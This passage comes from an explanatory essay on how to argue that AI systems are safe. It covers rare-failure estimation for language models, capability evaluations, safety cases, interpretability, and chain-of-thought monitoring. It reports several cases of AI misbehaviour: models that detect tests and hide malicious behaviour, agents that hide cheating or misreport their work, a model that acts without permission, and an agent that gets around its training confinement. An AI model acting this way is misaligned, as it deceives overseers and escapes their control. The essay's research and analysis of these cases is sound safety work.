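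The risk that remains if the argument fails, P(X|¬A), is even harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The New York collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had not accounted for survivorship bias. Their corrected upper bound on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion still held.

Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed would have to be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. The collider has since run for years without visible harm, but that is little evidence about a risk this small, and in some of the scenarios that Giddings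 and Mangano considered, a black hole would take thousands of years to grow.

A second argument reduces the danger to the extent that it can still hold if the first fails. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both fail one time in a million. If one in ten of the flaws in the first would also defeat the second, both fail one time in 10,000. The layers of the collider's safety case rely on different physics, so their flaws are more likely to be independent. But Mangano wrote both the black-hole paper and, with four others, the review that relied on it, so the checking was less independent than the physics.

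### Conditions for a mechanistic argument

The collider and reactor cases suggest six conditions that an argument must meet before it can replace a track record:

- It states a limit on the size or probability of a particular loss, and says for how much use the limit holds.
- Its premises have support from tests other than the clean record that it is supposed to replace.
- Those premises still hold in the new conditions, or the argument shows that the conditions are not really new, as with cosmic rays.
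- It covers routes to harm that nobody has listed, or relies on a barrier that would stop them all.
- Small errors in its steps leave the limit roughly intact, which usually means taking the worst case wherever there is doubt.
- The probability it claims is no lower than the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one, and people with no stake in the answer have looked for that flaw.

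## Estimating rare language-model failures before they occur

Language models are much easier to test for rare failures than nuclear reactors, which engineers can't wreck thousands of times to measure how often they fail. Engineers can give a model the same prompt thousands of times, or a million different prompts, and nobody has to act on the answers. They can therefore look for rare failures before release instead of waiting for them in use. Good enough estimates of how often they occur would supply some of the assurance that is missing according to premise 6.

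A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Engineers who have the model's weights can read these probabilities and calculate the chance of a particular answer without ever seeing the model give it. For example, if an answer has ten tokens, each with a one in ten chance of following the ones before it, the whole answer has a one in ten billion chance.

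Whether a failure occurs depends on which prompts users enter and which answers the model gives, and nobody knows either in advance. Some methods estimate the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to a single prompt. Others estimate how often a population of prompts will lead to failures.

### One prompt, many answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6 per cent of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, sampling randomly, 74 per cent got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

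Generating 10,000 answers per prompt is expensive, and even that many will usually miss a failure with a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling lowers the cost by drawing answers from a version of the model that fails more often, then correcting the estimate for the difference between the two versions.

To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues run the model on safe and unsafe examples and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtract the average for the safe examples from the average for the unsafe ones, then add the difference to the activations while the model runs. They can also blend this version with the original, or let it write only the first few tokens, to keep its answers close to those the original might give. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original would give it, divided by the probability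 that the unsafe version would.

Suppose only one answer to a prompt is harmful, and the original model gives it one time in 10,000 while the unsafe version gives it half the time. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002, so together they count as about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate of one in 10,000. If the 500 answers had come from the original model, there would have been a 95 per cent chance that none was harmful.

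In the experiments, importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This comparison can check only fairly common failures, since 10,000 answers seldom include a much rarer failure. If the original model sometimes gives a harmful answer that the unsafe version hardly ever gives, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

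Angell and colleagues then had a chatbot reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the models. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated that Phi-4, another of the five models, had a five in a trillion chance of answering it harmfully, but for one rewording they estimated 1.5 in 1,000, 300 million times higher. They could not feasibly confirm the lower figure by ordinary sampling, but they did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how the model will answer the next person who asks for the same thing in different words.

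### Guaranteed bounds

An estimate can be wrong in either direction, so a regulator might prefer a bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, where an answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Their program uses differences in activations to follow the branches most likely to lead to harm, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total cannot exceed the true probability, because a poor search can only miss harmful answers.

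In one test, researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three acids. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The search established that, with the model's usual amount of randomness, the probability of a harmful answer was at least four in ten million. The upper bound, which still came from ordinary sampling, was 5.2 per cent. The true probability could therefore be anywhere between two bounds that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

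A defender needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer, because a lower bound can prove a model unsafe but never safe. The upper bound is calculated with a method similar to the rule of three, so it falls only as harmless answers accumulate. Lowering it to one in a billion would take more than three billion harmless answers to the same prompt.

### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

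Developers cannot test every prompt that users will enter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set, say 1,000 prompts, from the same source as the prompts in deployment.
2. Find the probability p that each prompt produces the harmful answer, either by reading the probability of one specific answer or by asking many times.
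3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. The highest of 1,000 scores belongs to roughly a one in 1,000 prompt, and the tenth highest to a one in 100 prompt.
5. Fit a straight line, extend it to the rarity of interest and convert the score there back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. In many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. For these scores, this means ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the prompts become ten times rarer. In the example below, the exponent halves from −8 to −4 within the test set, so the forecast keeps halving it.

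| Rarity of the prompt | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−8, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2, or 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

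Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with 100,000 computer-generated prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were off by an average factor of at least about 3,000.

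Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to obtain from the model. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, Jones and colleagues predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the other prompts. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

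### Why the forecast was too low for eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

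In one example, which used the model Qwen3-0.6B, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The example was chosen because its error was large, but it required extrapolating only about eightfold. A developer who tests a million prompts and expects ten billion in deployment has to extrapolate 10,000-fold.

Part of the forecast error comes from which prompts happen to be in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this part follows the same pattern for every model, apart from its scale, and that with ten points it usually makes the forecast too high. The rest depends on the shape of the model's tail. If the scores of rarer prompts rise faster than a straight line, the forecast tends to be too low.

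The forecast can also be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, which is an instance of the masquerade problem. A better formula would not help if those prompts contain no information about the rare kind.

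Jones and colleagues may have done better because they used different prompts. For each substance, one model generated all the prompts from a single instruction, so they were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of real users.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose making forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large mock deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the mock deployment, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast error.

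Training can also make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In one trial without safeguards, forecasts improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The main version of the training therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Some rare prompts were especially likely to extract it, and most test sets contained none of them. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak by a factor of about 10^40, roughly as much as ordinary safety training did. The risk score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model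 before and after training. The password leaked in 388 replies before training and in none afterwards.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' ability to reply normally. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error, measured in powers of ten, fell by a factor of about 1.8. This version improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

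The training can correct the tail only for kinds of prompt that the mock deployments include. It gives little protection against a jailbreak nobody has thought of, much as a fault tree gives none against a failure route its designers left out.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Engineers can also apply importance sampling to prompts. They search for inputs that make a failure more likely, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the search favoring those inputs. If they find no failing inputs, this method cannot give a useful estimate.

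In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared estimating failure rates by finding failures with a method that doesn't need to find any. They tested tiny models of one, two and four layers on strings of random tokens. As a stand-in for failure, they used the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next, which happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true frequencies, but limited each method to 65,536 runs.

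An alternative method uses the model's activations just before it produces a token. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial sets of activations. The estimated probability is the share of these sets that would produce the target token.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than methods based on activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still think the activation methods are worth developing. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a code made by scrambling the input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate because all codes are about equally likely. They hope estimating low probabilities could eventually help detect models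 that behave well only during tests.

Combining the parts is valid only if they are independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts may not be. They can still become extreme together, much as one flood can disable both of a reactor's backup generators, and the estimate could then be far too low.

### Failures that come in degrees

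*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for estimating how likely rare failures are from a model's answers alone. It doesn't need the model's weights or activations, which companies usually keep secret for their best models. RareTrap adapts a technique that engineers have used since 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities, and it works on failures that come in degrees, such as answers that go on far too long.

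RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that get the longest answers. It makes small changes to those prompts to find others with answers at least as long, keeps the top tenth of the new group, and repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-off for the top tenth was 878 tokens in the first group, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth group, 33.5 per cent of answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The run used 3,700 answers, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

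The random prompts are strings of tokens that RareTrap chooses with the help of a second language model, and they do not represent what users write. Using a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

RareTrap also depends on partial failures to choose which prompts to change. If the failure is an answer of 20,000 tokens, a prompt that produces 8,000 is worth changing. If a harm has no smaller version, every prompt in the first group looks equally safe, and the method has no basis for choosing among them.

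### Simulating deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how an unreleased model will behave by testing it on real prompts instead of artificial ones. They work at OpenAI and use its records of past ChatGPT conversations. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same checks on real replies to see whether the forecast was right.

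Their study covers models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

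The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation's software and the real product's, which engineers could reduce.

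The simulation is also harder for a model to recognise as a test than conventional tests are. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This makes evaluation awareness less of a problem, though a capable model might still notice cues that the researchers missed.

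Simulations that use real prompts can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10 per cent. If the million conversations contain no failure, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3,000 failures in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. But if a new model's abilities lead people to use it in new ways, old conversations will not contain those uses.

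### From one prompt to a billion

If every prompt had the same one in ten million chance of causing a failure, a billion prompts would cause 100 failures on average. But the risk varies enormously between prompts, so the average may depend on a few of them.

If people send a model a billion prompts a day and one in a million asks for a particular set of dangerous instructions, the model receives 1,000 such requests a day. Suppose 999 of them each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting the instructions, while one has an unusual wording that works half the time.

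| Wording | Requests a day | Chance of success | Expected harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Unusual | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |

The model gives out the instructions about once every two days, nearly always in response to the unusual wording. A test of 100 such requests has a 90 per cent chance of missing that wording. If it does miss it, the test's designers would predict one harmful answer every 100 days, even if they measured the probability for each tested request perfectly. If someone published the unusual wording and 100 people a day used it, the same model would give out the instructions 50 times a day.

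### The tail of outputs and the tail of losses

These methods all estimate how often a model produces a certain output when its inputs come from an assumed source, but not how much damage the output does.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, which can't exceed 1, but the loss from one such answer could be anything from nothing to millions of deaths. Engineers can extrapolate the probability from thousands of measured prompts that almost produced a harmful answer, but there are no AI catastrophes from which to extrapolate the losses.

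In the example above, the model gives out the dangerous instructions about 186 times a year. Suppose one recipient in 100,000 uses them to carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. The model then causes one such attack every 540 years on average. If an attack kills ten people, the expected toll is about one death every 54 years. If it kills ten million, the expected toll is about 19,000 deaths a year, even though the model's outputs are the same. If deaths per attack have a Pareto tail with an α below 1, as deaths in past pandemics seem to, their average is infinite unless someone can justify a maximum.

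The experiments also measure failures that are easy to detect automatically, such as naming an acid, starting with an offensive word or writing 20,000 tokens. Naming an acid only repeats information found in any chemistry textbook. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long stretches of text or interaction with the outside world. For example, an agent that breaks into a company's systems may take hundreds of steps, each of which looks harmless by itself.

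An estimate of how often a model fails is nearly enough to judge the risk when the loss from each failure has a known limit, as with the chatbot that could wrongly refund at most $100. But if a model gives out instructions for making a pathogen once in ten million conversations, a billion conversations will produce about 100 sets of instructions, and the loss will depend on who receives them and what other obstacles they face.

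## What capability tests and model internals add

Leaked instructions matter only if they let somebody do harm they could not otherwise have done. This suggests a defence of language models that needs neither a track record nor an estimate of how often they fail. However people use a model, it can't cause a catastrophe if it lacks the capabilities the catastrophe requires. Another defence relies on looking inside the model to see what it is doing. If either defence works, premise 6 is false.

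### Inability in a safety case

Engineers set out such arguments in a safety case, a document that lays out the steps from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out that aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. For AI, *Safety Cases* distinguishes four types of argument.

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. |
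| Control | It could not cause one given the measures that restrain it. |
| Trustworthiness | It could do great harm but behaves well. |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. |

The table orders the arguments by how capable the model is. A weak model needs only the first argument. Once a model is too capable for that argument to hold, its developer has to rely on claims further down the table, which are harder to test.

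Evidence that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something a catastrophe would require, such as breaking into a well-defended network. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically plan to run these evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. A failure is informative only if the test is easier than the real task, so that a model that fails the test would surely fail the real task too. Testers also have to help the model as much as a determined attacker would, by switching off its refusals, giving it tools and letting it try repeatedly.

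A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a model can fail many times and still have it. By the rule of three, a model that has failed 100 times may still succeed 3 per cent of the time, and an attacker who made another 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A model that recognises the test might also fail on purpose. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a tester can't always tell whether it is trying.

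### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests of biology can't show whether a model would help someone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or gave them protocols. The five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease.

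The models did not appear to help people complete the three central tasks, which was the main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about 27 per cent of the time. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and the experts and experienced forecasters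 they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 per cent.

The result is still some evidence against the models doubling the odds. Given nine successes in total, a split of four to five is about 2.4 times as likely if the models make no difference as it is if they double the odds. An observer who initially thought those two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 29 per cent.

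Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some improvement at about 85 per cent. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of people without them, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people took the steps in sequence.

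The trial gives a defender some reassurance, because it makes a very large uplift for novices unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025. It also shows that written tests can exaggerate the danger. Leading models outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

How reassuring the trial is depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose that, without AI, there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that novices carry out an attack that kills ten million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. An uplift that multiplied that chance by 1.42 would add 420 expected deaths a year, and one that multiplied it by 2.62 would add 1,620. The trial's results are compatible with either increase, and with no increase at all.

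It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which may still stop most people. On the other hand, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one central task, and newer tools built for biology make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and no comparable public trial seems to have tested the models of 2026.

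### How inability arguments expire

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability evaluations were enough for those risks. Developers have since had to give up such arguments for some other harms.

Coulton (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI* that in December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "High" cybersecurity risk. The only higher level is Critical, which OpenAI reserves for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The August 2026 headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) was slightly premature, since OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out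 this level for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The distinction hardly matters for an inability argument, which fails once the developer can't rule out the ability, even if no one has confirmed it.

The argument that a model is incapable of harm can stop holding for one kind of harm while still holding for another. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5.5 at its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The company can still argue that the model is incapable of helping with novel weapons, but for known ones it has to argue that its safeguards work.

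Developers may set thresholds with a margin or treat a model as having crossed one as a precaution, so crossing a threshold does not mean that a catastrophe is close. But the reassurance then has to come from control or trustworthiness, and trustworthiness depends on what a model tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that researchers often measure this badly, by describing a situation to a model in a few lines and asking what it would do. A working agent receives many files and messages, often has to infer the important facts, and acts instead of choosing from a short list of options. They conclude that a model's answers to such questions are unlikely to represent its behaviour as an agent.

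More realistic tests can find real faults. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that pre-release tests can stop a bad model from being released, but it gives little indication of how many faults they miss.

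### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

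*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A safety case has to cover the training itself, the isolation of the model from outside systems, and live monitoring. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases into its process by November. Zvi thinks the plan would be a great improvement if fully carried out but isn't sure it would be enough.

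The dissenting report is a sensible way to guard against unnoticed flaws in an argument, although its author still works for OpenAI. Timing is a harder problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but a case for a training run has to be made before the finished system exists, when nobody can test what it will be able to do.

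An inability argument covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described this problem in an essay on 22 November. He tracks progress by how well models predict the next token, and several important abilities appeared at levels of accuracy that nobody had identified in advance. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more abilities to appear as accuracy improves, that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be, and that it may not be testing for them.

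### The white-box argument

*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, makes the optimists' case that AI should be much easier to control than a person. Parents and teachers influence children fairly well, even though they can't read or rewrite a child's brain. Developers can read every number in a neural network. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's score, then adjusts all the weights to improve it. Developers can also put the same model through any number of situations without real consequences. Belrose and Pope call such a system a white box.

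Developers have this access and Taleb's turkey did not, but a developer who can read billions of numbers doesn't necessarily know what they mean. Belrose and Pope can reply that training works without such understanding, which is true as long as the score measures the right thing and the unwanted behaviour appears during training. OpenAI had complete access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI's training had taught them to hide their cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal.

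So the white-box argument requires both access to a model's internals and a way to tell from them what the model is doing. Interpretability research tries to provide the second.

### Words that a model does not say

Anthropic researchers described a new method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and between layers it holds a long list of numbers for each token. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in that list at one layer would alter the final layer, from which the model's words come, both at that token and at later ones. On a single prompt, this would mix up what the numbers generally stand for with how that prompt happens to use them, so they average over 1,000 prompts:

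J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of what a model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says it. The lens multiplies a layer's numbers by J, a table of numbers computed for that layer and known in calculus as a Jacobian, then converts the result into words. When asked to count to five while introspecting deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done" along the way.

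Reading these representations would be of little use if the model did not use them, so the researchers tested this by suppressing them. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning, so it does seem to use them to think. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model.

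During some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had detected the test. Suppressing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. This is direct evidence that a good test record can depend on the model detecting the test. The lens also showed revealing words in two models trained to misbehave: "reward" and "bias" in one that pandered to the biases of the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

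The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the implanted representations largely undid the improvement. Belrose and Pope could reasonably cite this as support, because the developers understood the change well enough to reverse most of it.

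This evidence does not guarantee that a model is safe. The researchers think the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. Its basic version finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The lens cannot read most of what the model represents. If "secretly" does not appear in the readings, the model may have no secret, or it may represent one in some other way.

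The record of successes is also short. Even if the two misbehaving models were a random sample of all such models, finding the problem in both would rule out only miss rates above 78 per cent, by the exact form of the rule of three. And the researchers knew what to look for, because the misbehaviour was deliberate.

In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic says it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It aims instead for a clear argument that ideally bounds the probability of catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young write that researchers do not yet understand the internals of models well enough to use them to evaluate safety rigorously, so practically all useful assessments still rely on behaviour.

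### Reading the chain of thought

An easier way to follow a model's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning steps that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A monitor can catch a model that writes that it is going to cheat, but if the model cheats without mentioning it, the monitor has to detect this from the model's actions alone.

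If a model's training score depends on the content of its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. OpenAI found that it had accidentally scored the chains of thought of several released models during training. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the change is. OpenAI has some reason to play the problem down because it sells the models, but it also uses the problem to argue for limits that would bind its rivals.

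Pachocki expects methods for auditing alignment to keep getting worse, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example. The proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

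OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on confinement during training. It now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. Confinement can work even if the model is misaligned, but only if the model can't get around it. In September, an agent got through a gap in the company's restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

### How far the evidence meets the conditions

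The table compares both kinds of evidence with the six conditions for an argument that can replace a track record.

| Condition | Capability tests | Inspection of the model |
|---|---|---|
| States a limit on a loss | In part: an ability is missing, so one route is closed | No |
| Support from outside the clean record | Yes | Yes, though mostly from a few experiments |
| Holds in new conditions | Until a better model or better tools arrive | Unknown, and chains of thought are getting harder to use |
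| Covers routes that nobody has listed | No | Only if the danger shows up in a readable form |
| Survives small errors | Yes, if the model fails by a wide margin | No |
| Allows for its own flaws, with outside checks | In part | In part |

Capability tests came closest to meeting all six when models were weak. Nobody needed years of experience to know that GPT-2 could not guide a novice through making a virus. It fell so far short that no plausible testing mistake would have mattered. It was also too weak for routes to disaster that nobody had listed, as long as they required similar skill. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability no longer leaves any such margin. Anthropic's argument about novel biological weapons depends on how far Opus 5.5 falls short of the threshold and how hard the testers tried to get it to reach that threshold.

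Inspecting a model's internals does not meet the first condition, because nobody can yet turn the findings into an upper bound on the chance that the model will do harm. The findings can still raise or lower an estimate of that chance, and inspection may be most useful as a check on capability tests.

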